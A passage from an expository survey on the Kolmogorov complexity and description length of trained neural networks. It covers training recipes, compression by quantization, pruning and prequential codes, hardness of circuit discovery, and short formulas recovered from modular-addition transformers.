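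Seiller gives the missing condition in a remark after the definition, writing that a succinct algorithm A shows P to have low Kolmogorov complexity when it comes with "a fixed implementation procedure" that turns A into P. This procedure rules out the one-arrow algorithm only if it fixes which program each name stands for without reference to P. Otherwise, the length of those programs must count as part of the description. The one-arrow algorithm then needs a few bits for its graph and the full length of P for its label, so it is no shorter than P.

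A description can still be shorter than the program when an operation recurs. Suppose a program consists of 50 copies of the same 10,000-bit routine in a row, 500,000 bits in total. Its graph has 50 arrows, and two 6-bit numbers specify the endpoints of each, so the graph takes 600 bits. The graph and one copy of the routine together take 10,600 bits, about 1/47 of the program's length.

An interpretability circuit can look shorter than it is in the same way, for example when a box in the diagram is labeled "retrieves the fact" but only the original weights specify how.

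Like a compiler, a fixed procedure produces one program per algorithm, but a trained network may carry out the algorithm with noisy weights that no compiler would produce. Such a network would have no succinct algorithm, even if its method were simple, unless the definition allowed a residual. Seiller mentions allowing some error in the implementation as a direction for future work.

### Trained networks are not random draws

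Even with the procedure fixed, the proposition counts all programs equally, whereas training is more likely to produce some than others. A property of most programs therefore need not hold for most trained networks, just as most strings of 10,000 letters are gibberish but most books are not. Seiller limits his conclusion to "generic parameter configurations". He leaves open whether trained networks have a structure that deserves to be called a succinct algorithm, and he expects that any such structure could be described from the training data.

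The random starting values of the weights do not change this. Training software usually gets them from a pseudorandom generator, a short program that expands a seed of perhaps 64 bits into as many numbers as the network needs. The numbers look random, but the generator and the seed describe them completely. A 64-bit seed can produce at most 2⁶⁴ starting points, while the example matrix alone has 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible settings.

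### The training recipe as a description

The same reasoning extends from the starting values to the trained weights. Anyone who has the training code, the seed and the data can run the code and obtain the weights, so

K(weights) ≤ |code| + |seed| + |data| + constant,

where K is the Kolmogorov complexity and the vertical bars stand for length in bits. The code here includes the architecture, the settings of the training procedure and the order of the data.

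The bound is exact only if the run is exactly repeatable. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), a study of language models and brain data, warns that retraining its models from the same corpus and recorded configurations does not give bit-identical results across devices. Floating-point sums can round differently when a device adds the same numbers in another order. An exact recipe must therefore also fix the order of the additions or include a residual that corrects the differences.

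How good the bound is depends mostly on the data. Suppose a network with a million 16-bit weights learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. Listing all 9,409 pairs with their answers takes about 198,000 bits, but one line of code can generate them. A training script of 100 lines with 40 characters each takes 32,000 bits, while the weights take 16 million. The script is 500 times shorter if the software library it calls counts as part of the description language.

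For language models, by contrast, the training recipe is longer than the weights. Ai2's *Language models* page describes OLMo 2, a family of open models with 7 and 13 billion weights, trained on up to 5 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per weight, the larger model takes 26 gigabytes. At 17 bits per token, enough for a vocabulary of about 131,000 entries, 5 trillion tokens take about 10.6 terabytes. The text would have to be compressed about 400-fold to make the recipe as short as the weights file. Repeated passages would help, but ordinary text compression falls far short of that.

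Developers of several newer models have published the training recipe as well as the weights. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompany releases that include training code and intermediate checkpoints, and Interconnects' *Olmo 3* announcement lists the full training data, code and logs. With these releases, people can audit how the models were trained, whether or not the recipe is shorter than the weights.

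Several models can also share one corpus. The research group EleutherAI trained the 16 Pythia models on the same data in the same order, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) recounts, and published the code and the 825 GiB corpus. If a reader already has that corpus, each further model takes little more than a configuration file and a seed to specify. The conditional Kolmogorov complexity of the weights given the data is therefore very small, even though the data are large.

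Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, expect the data to be the part that is hard to compress. They contrast tic-tac-toe, where three rules are enough to avoid losing any of the 255,168 possible games, with Go, which has no known short set of rules for strong play. Recognising objects requires many unrelated facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. They argue that a model that handles such a domain well must contain this information, so no compact description of the model could do the task. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, a 2020 review, likewise counts the architecture, objective and learning rule as compact but calls the dataset "undeniably non-compact".

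The counting argument is plausible for isolated facts, but it doesn't prove anything about a particular network. OLMo 2's 26 gigabytes of weights can't hold everything in 10.6 terabytes of text, and nobody knows how much of what they do hold is incompressible. Even if the list of facts is long, the account of how the network stores and retrieves them could be short.

A short recipe does not explain a mechanism either. The 100-line script for remainders does not show which neurons compute what, and finding out would require running it and studying the trained network. Changing the seed alters at most 64 bits of the script but can change every weight. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so hours of training add nothing to the description's length. Lillicrap and Kording regard knowing the recipe as real understanding, and as more useful than knowing the weights for building new systems.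 But they concede that the recipe does not enable anyone to say how the network tells a cat from a dog. They suggest a demanding test for an account that does explain this, which is whether a programmer could use it to write a powerful network directly, without training.

### Small weights and short programs

Training often includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly after each step. Musat (2026) proves in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that, for one class of networks, the smallest weights and the shortest programs are closely related.

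In this class every weight is a whole multiple of a fixed step δ and lies within a fixed range. To measure a network's size, raise the absolute value of each weight to a power p of at least 1 (2 gives the sum of squares), add the results and divide by δᵖ. Let S(f) be the smallest total for any network that computes the function f. Musat's theorem is that

S(f) ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

which means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as K(f) grows. Every nonzero weight adds at least 1 to the total, so the theorem is largely about how few nonzero weights a function needs.

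The proof has two directions.

1. **From a network to a program.** Take a network whose total is S. It has at most S nonzero weights, so at most S neurons receive any input, and the rest can go. The remaining matrices have at most S rows and columns. Giving the column of each nonzero weight takes log₂ S bits. The row counts, the values of the weights and the code that simulates the network add only a number of bits proportional to S. The function therefore has a program of about S log₂ S bits.
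2. **From a program to a network.** Musat stores the program in the positions of the nonzero weights. A 4 by 4 matrix with three nonzero entries has 560 possible patterns, enough to store 9 bits even if all three entries are equal. In larger matrices each nonzero weight stores more bits, so a program of n bits needs about n/log₂ n of them. A small part of the network reads the pattern and another simulates a universal Turing machine, which runs the program.

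If training reached this minimum, a list of the nonzero weights and their positions would already be about as long as the shortest program for the function, so no explanation that specified the network's output on every input could be much shorter. The weights might also be unreadable, since in Musat's construction most of them store a compressed program in a pattern of zeros and nonzeros.

The theorem requires a looped network, which applies the same transformer block repeatedly while its context grows by one token per step. This lets it carry out any computation a Turing machine can. The theorem does not cover transformers that run once through a fixed number of layers. For these networks, Musat refers to a 2025 result by Jacot, which uses the size of the smallest Boolean circuit that approximates a function to bound the smallest weight norm of a network that does the same.

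The two sides also approach each other slowly as the program grows. For a program of 2²⁰ bits, about a million, K/log₂ K is roughly 52,000, but the storage matrix in the construction has about 386,000 nonzero weights, about seven times as many. For a program of two terabytes, the matrix still has about twice as many nonzero weights as K/log₂ K.

The theorem also does not show that training finds the minimum. It covers only the global optimum, and Musat's result on compression during learning also assumes a weight decay strength that matches the complexity of the task. Drawing weights independently at random does not produce the same preference for short programs. Musat shows that as looped networks grow, either networks with small weights become vanishingly rare or almost none of the networks ever produce output. He calls this a partial result and notes that earlier work on networks without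 loops had positive findings.

### Why no program finds the shortest description

Suppose a program could compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. A second program could then go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity of at least a million bits. It would consist of the first program, a short search loop and the number one million, which takes 20 bits. If the first program had 10,000 bits, the second would be only slightly longer, yet it would print a string that has no program shorter than a million bits. This is a contradiction. The same argument rules out a longer first program if we replace one million with a large enough number, so no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string.

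*How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) gives a stronger version, in which a program that never gives a wrong value for a string's complexity can give values for only finitely many strings. The paper also shows how to approximate the complexity from above. The method runs every program up to the length of the string plus a constant for t steps, records the length of the shortest one that has printed the string, and repeats with a larger t. The estimate eventually reaches the true value, but there is no general way to tell when it has, because a shorter program may still be running.

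A researcher can prove that a network has a short description by writing one down, but there is no general method of proving that it has none. When a search for a short description fails, one may still exist.

Vitányi also reports that, for any string, a polynomial-time algorithm can list candidate descriptions, one of which is at most a constant number of bits longer than the shortest. The algorithm does not identify which one, and some candidates may run forever when tested.

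In practice, people estimate complexity with ordinary compression software. Vitányi defends this for natural data by assuming that the data contain no hidden mathematical constructions, such as the digits of π. Weights that retain traces of a pseudorandom initialization violate this assumption, since no ordinary compressor will recover the seed. Their compressed size is therefore only an upper bound on the length of their shortest description.

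### How hard it is to find a small circuit

Finding a circuit is at least computable, because a network has finitely many neurons and one can try every subset. But there are too many subsets to try in practice, since a model with half a million neurons has about 3 × 10⁵⁰ subsets of ten neurons.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, ask whether much faster methods exist. They study multilayer perceptrons and define a circuit as a subset of the network's neurons, measuring its size by the number of neurons it contains. A sufficient circuit gives the same output as the full network when all the other neurons are set to zero. They distinguish circuits that must do this only on known inputs from those that must do it on every possible input.

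| Problem | Known inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit below a given size | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count such circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a small set of neurons to patch so that the output becomes a chosen one | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a small set of neurons that overlaps with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
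| Find a sufficient circuit of any size and one neuron it cannot lose | Polynomial time | Open |

Checking a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem is quick, but no known algorithm finds an answer in polynomial time in every case, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. Finding a small circuit that suffices for one input is NP-complete, and checking a candidate takes only one run. If the circuit must suffice for all inputs, even checking a candidate may require a search through them, so the problem belongs to the harder class Σ₂ᵖ. #P-complete problems require counting solutions.

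Finding a sufficient circuit remains intractable even when the network's depth, its numbers of inputs and outputs, its largest weight and the size of the circuit are all small. The problem is W[1]-hard in these quantities, so under standard assumptions no algorithm can confine the exponential growth in its running time to them. A shallow network is therefore not automatically easy to analyse.

Allowing approximate answers does not remove the difficulty, at least for the kinds of approximation that Adolfi and colleagues examine. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a sufficient circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum size, or one arbitrarily close to the minimum in percentage terms. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out three kinds of probabilistic algorithm. All these results depend on standard conjectures in complexity theory. Ruling out arbitrarily close approximation does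 not by itself rule out a weaker guarantee, such as a circuit at most ten times the minimum size.

The last row of the table shows what becomes feasible when the circuit can be any size. Adolfi and colleagues call a sufficient circuit quasi-minimal if it contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks it. An algorithm can find one quickly by starting with the full network and removing neurons one by one until the output changes. The set just before the change is sufficient, and removing the last neuron breaks it. The method is fast because the circuit doesn't have to be small, and if the first removal changes the output, the circuit is the entire network.

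According to Adolfi and colleagues, this explains much of why automated circuit discovery has had mixed results. A widely used algorithm by Conmy and colleagues (2023) goes through the components one at a time and removes each one that has little effect on the behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems, but it works well for finding quasi-minimal circuits. Such a circuit may contain many unnecessary neurons and may fail on inputs outside the test set.

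Like the counting bound, these hardness results leave the case of trained networks open, because they concern the worst case and a trained network may have structure that makes its circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think the experimental evidence so far is against it. They also note that the per-input problems in NP can be converted into satisfiability problems, which mature solvers often handle well in practice.

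Another open possibility is to accept a small error in the output. The sufficient circuits in these theorems must match the network's output exactly, but interpretability researchers usually accept a circuit that comes close. Adolfi and colleagues leave approximating the output to future work, and say that moving from binary to continuous outputs does not necessarily make a problem easier.

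## How far trained weights compress without an explanation

Engineers routinely compress networks to run on cheaper hardware without working out what the individual weights do. A formula or circuit that is shorter than the original weight file may still be longer than the compressed one, so its length should be compared with that of the compressed file.

### Quantization and pruning

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, use a simple version. They choose a range from −m to m, move every weight outside it to the nearer end, and round all the weights to evenly spaced values. They search for the m that does the least damage. A weight takes 4 bits with 15 permitted values and 8 bits with 255.

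Pruning sets some weights to zero, often those already closest to zero, and stores only the rest. The file must also record which weights remain. If a tenth of them do, their positions take about 0.47 bits per original weight and their 16-bit values take another 1.6, for a total of about 2.1 bits. Quantizing the remaining weights to 4 bits lowers the total to 0.87. Researchers also prune networks to isolate circuits, but pruning compresses a network equally well whether or not anyone examines the remaining weights.

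Small image classifiers compress well. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) cites a network for recognising handwritten digits that takes 8.6 million bits at 32 bits per weight. Pruning and quantization reduce it to 400,000 bits, about 1.5 bits per weight, while its accuracy stays at 98.4%.

Language models lose more when compressed. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on made-up biographies until they could hold no more facts, then quantized the models. They kept nearly all the facts at 8 bits per weight, but only about a third at 4 bits. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) mention models with fewer than 2 bits per weight that retain "much of their utility", so models can shrink further if they are not full of facts or their users don't need every fact.

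How much extra loss is tolerable depends on the purpose. A language model's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Urdshals and colleagues allow quantization to raise the loss by 0.5, because damage climbs steeply beyond that point. With natural logarithms, this increase multiplies the typical p by 0.61 and adds 0.72 bits to the encoding of each token. Suppose this increase in loss let a model's 6.9 billion 16-bit weights shrink to nothing. That would save 110 billion bits, but encoding text with the worse model would use up that saving after 153 billion tokens, about a thirtieth of the text that Ai2 used for OLMo 2.

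### Codes for weights and errors together

A two-part code adds the number of bits needed to describe a network's weights to the number needed to describe its errors. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp applied this to neural networks in 1993, and Blier and Ollivier compare that method with several others. In their comparison, Alice and Bob have the same images, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. Without a network, the labels for the 60,000 digits in the MNIST dataset take 199,000 bits, because each label is one of ten possibilities.

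If Alice sends a trained network and then corrects its mistakes, the compressed network alone takes 400,000 bits, twice as many as the labels do.

Restricting the training gives a much shorter description. A random seed fixes a starting point and 290 random directions in the space of all possible weights, and training adjusts only how far to move along each direction. The resulting network reaches 90% accuracy on MNIST. The seed and the 290 distances, which take 9,280 bits at 32 bits each, determine every weight exactly, but they don't show how the network recognises a digit.

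Hinton and van Camp's variational code saves bits by leaving the weights imprecise. Training gives each weight a probability distribution, usually a bell curve with its own centre and width, instead of a single value. If α is the distribution that Alice and Bob agreed on in advance and β the one after training, the total length is

KL(β‖α) + the average cost of the labels under β,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far β has moved from α. A weight whose curve is an eighth as wide as before costs about 3 bits on average. A weight whose curve has not changed costs nothing.

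Alice still has to send specific values, which takes more bits than the formula allows for. The bits-back argument, which *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) traces to Hinton and van Camp, accounts for the difference. Alice uses a string of random bits to pick the values from β. Once Bob has decoded the labels, he can repeat her training, obtain β and work out which random bits she used. Those bits can carry a second message, so they do not count towards the length of the first. The choice of α remains somewhat arbitrary, though *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that an asymptotically optimal family of variational codes exists for one type of transformer.

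The prequential code avoids sending any weights:

1. Alice sends the first few labels without help from a network.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same network, from the same seed, on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice encodes the next block of labels with the network's predictions, and Bob decodes them with his identical copy.
4. Both retrain on everything sent so far and repeat from step 3.

Good predictions make the later blocks cheap, and at the end Bob has the trained network as well as the labels. Blier and Ollivier also tried the codes on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten categories:

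| Code | MNIST (bits) | Accuracy | CIFAR-10 (bits) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network | 199,000 | 10% | 166,000 | 10% |
| 32-bit weights | over 8,600,000 | 98.4% | over 428,000,000 | 92.9% |
| Compressed weights | over 400,000 | 98.4% | over 14,000,000 | 93.3% |
| Random directions | over 9,280 | 90% | over 92,800 | 70% |
| Variational | 22,200 | 98.2% | 89,000 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4,100 | 99.5% | 45,300 | 93.3% |

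The entries marked "over" leave out the code length needed to correct the labels. The variational code compresses surprisingly badly, given that its training minimises exactly the length in the table. Blier and Ollivier aren't sure why, but suspect that bell curves poorly approximate the true uncertainty about the weights.

The 4,100 bits are a conditional length, because the code assumes Bob already has the images, which take 376 million bits uncompressed. The code works like the training recipe from the previous section, with the labels compressed. Bob also has to train the network many times.

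### What prequential regret proves

The prequential code transmits the labels and the network in the same bits, so it isn't obvious how many of those bits describe the network. Blier and Ollivier suggest subtracting from the total the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the final network. The difference is called the prequential regret. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) represents a similar quantity as an area. If a curve shows the bits needed for each new label as training proceeds, the network's description length is the area between the curve and the level at which it settles.

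*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* turns this interpretation into a theorem. Let X be the inputs, Y the labels and θ the weights, and let H stand for entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify something. Under a condition explained below,

average regret ≥ H(θ | X) − H(θ | X, Y).

If training is fully repeatable, X and Y determine θ and the last term is zero. The regret is then an upper bound on the average length of the weights in one specific code. This code gives short codewords to the weights that training on these inputs would often produce across all the labels the inputs might have had. Nobody can write the code down for a real network, since that would require knowing the result of training on every possible labelling.

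The condition requires the trained network to assign the training labels a probability at least as high as the one someone would infer from the inputs, the weights and the training procedure. It may fail if the network fits its data badly, or if it has memorised so much that the weights nearly reveal the labels. There is no direct way to check the condition for a real network.

The full prequential length is a weaker upper bound on the information the weights hold about the labels, but it needs no such condition. Weights computed from inputs and labels cannot hold more bits about the labels than the labels contain, and the prequential code uses at least that many bits on average. When a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the amount subtracted from the prequential length to get the regret is close to zero, so the two bounds are nearly equal.

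Across 540 image classifiers, the regret correlated at 0.92 with the gap between training and test loss. This supports using it to predict generalization but does not test the bound on the length of the weights. Among another 99 networks, three that had barely learned their training data had negative regret, which cannot be an upper bound on any length.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the final network's loss on new examples from the prequential code length, instead of its loss on the training examples. This makes a large difference for memorised data. Suppose the labels are 10,000 coin tosses. No network can predict a toss it has not seen, so the prequential code takes at least 10,000 bits on average. A network that ends up memorising every toss has a regret of about 10,000 bits. On new tosses it does no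 better than chance, so its excess description length is zero or negative. Unlike the regret, excess description length leaves out stored information about the labels that doesn't help with new inputs.

### Bits of knowledge per weight

An explanation can replace many answers with one rule only if the answers follow a rule. Coin tosses and most birthdays do not. Two groups have measured how much information without such a rule language models can store.

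Allen-Zhu and Li generated up to 20 million fictional people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun chosen at random. These attributes come to 47.6 bits per person, and the name adds a few more. The researchers trained models with 1 million to 500 million weights on biographies written from the data. They added up the loss on only the words that carry facts to measure how many bits each model still lacked.

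When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per weight, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 appearances, this fell to about 1 bit. Network width and depth made little difference, and even models without MLPs reached about 2 bits with 1,000 appearances. Storing the facts about 10 million people would take about 516 million bits, or about 258 million weights at 2 bits per weight.

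Morris and colleagues used data with no structure: 704-bit strings, each made of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million weights on ever larger sets of strings and measured how many bits the trained model saved in encoding them. The savings grew with the amount of data, then levelled off at an average of 3.51 bits per weight for 16-bit weights and 3.83 for 32-bit weights. Doubling the storage for each weight therefore increased the model's capacity by only 9%. Morris and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds, because training may not find the best possible weights.

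The number of bits per weight depends on the design of the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trains small transformers on random labels and finds 0.78 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight to estimate the undisclosed sizes of models from tests of how many obscure facts they can recall.

The facts a network stores set a minimum length for any complete description of it. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for random facts, showing that a network of any architecture needs enough possible weight settings to distinguish the different possible sets of facts. The facts must be random because a designer could build a fixed set into the architecture and need no weights for it. The same counting argument applies to descriptions written as circuits, formulae or English. A model with a trillion weights that stored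 2 bits of random facts per weight would need a description of at least 250 gigabytes, an eighth of the size of its 16-bit file. This gives a rough number for Lillicrap and Kording's view that a good model of a rich domain cannot be compact.

Real language models may store well below this limit. The experiments measured how much models can store when the data contain only arbitrary facts, repeated many times. Web text contains many regularities and much useless material. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part of biographies with seven parts of junk text, models stored 20 times fewer useful facts when each fact appeared 100 times. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the gap to a factor of two.

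The floor also depends on what the reader already has. Someone with the table of fictional people needs to learn only that the network stores this table and which entries it gets wrong. The floor applies only to descriptions that must reproduce the facts, not to an account of how the network looks them up.

### The local learning coefficient

A trained network's loss often hardly changes when its weights move in certain directions. For example, if two weights matter only through their sum, one can go up while the other goes down by the same amount. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how much of this freedom exists around a trained solution. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds the solution's by at most ε shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ.

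With two weights a and b and the solution at zero, three loss functions illustrate the definition:

- For a² + b², the region is a disc with area πε, so λ = 1.
- For a², the value of b is irrelevant. The region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½.
- For a²b⁴, the region is larger still along both axes, and λ = ¼.

Specifying a point in the region takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits. For ε = 1/256, that is 8, 4 and 2 bits in the three cases. If each of a network's d weights mattered independently, λ would be d/2, so 2λ is a kind of effective number of weights, though it need not be a whole number.

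Urdshals and colleagues prove that a two-part code can encode n examples in about λ log n more bits than the ideal code. The two-part code gives the shortest codewords to the distributions that occupy the most volume in weight space. For a million weights that all matter and a million examples, the excess is about 10 million bits. If λ were ten times smaller, it would be about 1 million. The proof assumes that the examples are independent and that some setting of the weights matches their true distribution exactly.

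A less formal argument connects λ to quantization. The rounding grid has to be fine enough for a cell of the grid to fit inside the low-loss region, which suggests that each weight needs about

(λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

bits. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, saved at many points during training. For each one they found the coarsest grid that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. They estimated λ by letting the weights drift randomly around the solution and measuring how much the loss rose on average. As training went on, the estimated λ increased and the models needed finer grids. A straight line fitted the relation closely, with an R² of 0.98, although the fit covers only part of the training run.

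Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate of λ is sensitive to its settings and probably differs from the true value. The experiments therefore show that λ tracks compressibility, but they don't show that the minimum file size can be calculated from it. A low λ means that many weight settings are equally good, and a compressor can exploit this without an explanation of why. It doesn't identify the network's components or what they do.

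### Trained weights and their starting values

Training seems to make weights harder to compress in the Pythia experiments, but Bakhtiarifard, Chen and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs*. They estimated the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights of 200 pretrained image models and compared it with the same estimate for weights at random initialization. They conclude that training lowers the complexity by introducing repeated patterns.

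Urdshals and colleagues ask how many bits are needed to preserve a network's loss, whereas Bakhtiarifard and colleagues estimate how many would reproduce the weights themselves. The two can differ. An untrained network predicts nothing useful, so rounding its weights coarsely does little harm, even if the exact weights look patternless.

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues estimate the complexity of weights by writing them as bits and cutting them into small blocks. They score each distinct block by simulating a huge number of small Turing machines, and a block that many machines print counts as simple. Repeats of a block add only the logarithm of the number of times it occurs. They warn that for large models the estimate becomes uninformative and approaches ordinary entropy, which depends only on how often each block occurs. They also note that the method is meant mainly for binary data, so it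 can mislead when applied to weights.

Like ordinary compression software, the estimate also cannot recover the seed that generated the starting weights. The true Kolmogorov complexity of those starting weights is tiny, and training probably raises it because the trained weights also depend on the data. The drop that Bakhtiarifard and colleagues report is therefore in visible disorder, not true Kolmogorov complexity.

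They also developed a training method, Mosaic-of-Motifs, that forces weights to repeat. It divides a network's n weights into m blocks of s weights each and allows only k different blocks, called motifs. With q bits per weight, a complete description takes at most

ksq + m⌈log₂ k⌉

bits, plus a constant. The first term lists the motifs, and the second states which motif goes where. For an image model called Tiny-ViT, with blocks of two weights and one motif for every 20 blocks, this is about a third of the original length, or 10.6 bits per weight if the original uses 32. Accuracy was 87.0%, against 86.6% for ordinary training.

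That is more than the 8 bits per weight of simple rounding, though the bound is conservative. In another Tiny-ViT run, the most common quarter of the motifs filled 44% of the blocks after the first pass through the data and 64% after 200 passes. A code with shorter labels for common motifs would therefore use fewer bits. Fewer than 1% of the motifs were all zeros, so the savings come from repetition rather than pruning.

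Bakhtiarifard and colleagues found that the method produces different weights from ordinary training, with similar accuracy. The short description is of this new network, and the network that ordinary training would have produced still has a long description.

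## Small networks rewritten as formulas and programs

Researchers who have worked out how a small network computes its answers can sometimes replace it with a description thousands of times shorter, a far greater reduction than pruning and quantization achieve. Almost all of these networks learned tasks that follow an exact rule, such as adding, sorting or copying.

### A transformer that adds on a circle

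In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so the answer for 100 and 50 is 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network memorised these within about 1,400 passes through the data but needed around 10,000 to get the other pairs right, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. The jump did not happen without weight decay or another form of regularisation.

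The published architecture determines the number of weights:

| Part of the network | Size | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings (113 numbers and "=") | 114 × 128 | 14,592 |
| Position embeddings | 3 × 128 | 384 |
| Attention | 4 heads with 4 matrices of 32 × 128 | 65,536 |
| MLP, into the neurons | 512 × 128, plus 512 biases | 66,048 |
| MLP, out of the neurons | 128 × 512, plus 128 biases | 65,664 |
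| Output logits | 113 × 128 | 14,464 |
| Total | | 226,688 |

At 16 bits each, they take 3.6 million bits.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers on circles and adds them as angles. Each circle has a frequency k, and neighbouring numbers are k/113 of a full turn apart. The network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each one, it does the following, where w = 2πk/113.

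1. The embedding turns the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching identity for the sine.
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). This equals 1 when c is correct and is smaller otherwise.

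The logit of c is then a weighted sum of the five cosines:

logit(c) ≈ Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

A single frequency would not separate the answers well. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer. With k = 35, the same answer scores −0.990, so its total across frequencies is well below the correct answer's.

There are 56 possible frequencies, so each takes 6 bits to specify. With a 16-bit coefficient for each, the five frequencies and their coefficients take 110 bits. The formula fits in fewer than 80 characters of code, which adds at most 640 bits. The whole description takes about 750 bits, roughly 4,800 times fewer than the weights take.

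### How much of the network the formula keeps

When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's logits with the formula, the loss on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. One wrong answer among the roughly 8,900 unseen pairs would raise the average loss to at least 7 × 10⁻⁵, so both the network and the formula answer every unseen pair correctly.

The formula explains 95% of the variance of the 1.44 million logits, one for each combination of a, b and c, but it does not reproduce them exactly. If the errors follow a bell curve, the formula saves only about 2 bits per logit, and a list of corrections at 16-bit precision would take around 20 million bits. The weights produce the exact logits from 3.6 million bits. The formula is therefore an excellent compression of the answers, but the weights are a shorter description of the exact logits.

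Ablations support the claim that the network computes these cosines. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the ten directions in the MLP's activations that carry the five sines and cosines, the loss halved. Removing those ten directions instead raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from random guessing.

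Describing the internal steps takes more room than describing the logits. The two matrices between the neurons and the logits hold 80,000 weights. Nanda and colleagues approximated the product of these matrices, with an error below 0.55% of its norm, using the five frequencies and ten lists of 512 numbers. The lists take about 82,000 bits, over 100 times as many as the formula, and cover only the last step. For the previous step, they replaced each of 433 of the 512 neurons with a simple polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency, which raised the loss by 3%. The other 79 neurons still depend on the 80,512 weights of the embeddings and attention heads. Researchers working on proofs later described the neurons as doing a kind of numerical integration.

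For someone who wants only the answers, the expression (a+b)%113 is a much shorter description, at nine characters, or 72 bits. It includes nothing about frequencies or circles, so it would be equally correct for a network that worked in another way.

### Different algorithms for the same task

Networks trained on modular addition work in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. The standard transformer used the method above, which they call the Clock. In the other, every token drew equally on all the others, whatever the input. This network also placed the numbers on circles, but it used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

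The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two inputs on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line gives the answer. The method fails when the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then at the centre, where all the lines meet. Its logits for one frequency are

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)),

and the added first factor shrinks towards zero for such pairs. The network makes up for the weakness by using several circles. With only one circle left, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three it was 91.4%. The standard transformer reached 100% with three.

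Zhong and colleagues suggest that which algorithm a network learns depends on which operations it can do easily. The Clock has to multiply functions of the two inputs, which attention can do. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. When the researchers gradually strengthened the attention, networks switched fairly abruptly from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched.

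On one isolated circle of the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits. The Clock formula still explained about 75%, although it describes the wrong mechanism. A high share of explained variance is therefore weak evidence for a formula unless someone has also tested the alternatives.

Both formulae are short, since the extra factor adds only about 25 characters of code. But many networks fit neither. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had circular embeddings, and the share was 6% to 12% among those with two to four layers. In some of the others, the embeddings lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of these networks to future work. The same nine-character description covers the answers of all these networks, but nobody knows how briefly their mechanisms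 can be described.

Networks that do use frequencies can differ in how many they use. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from other random seeds, and each used three or four frequencies, with different values each time. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work which found that one-layer MLPs use half as many frequencies as there are numbers. For 113 numbers, that means all 56 possible frequencies, and their coefficients take 896 bits.

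### From recurrent networks to Python

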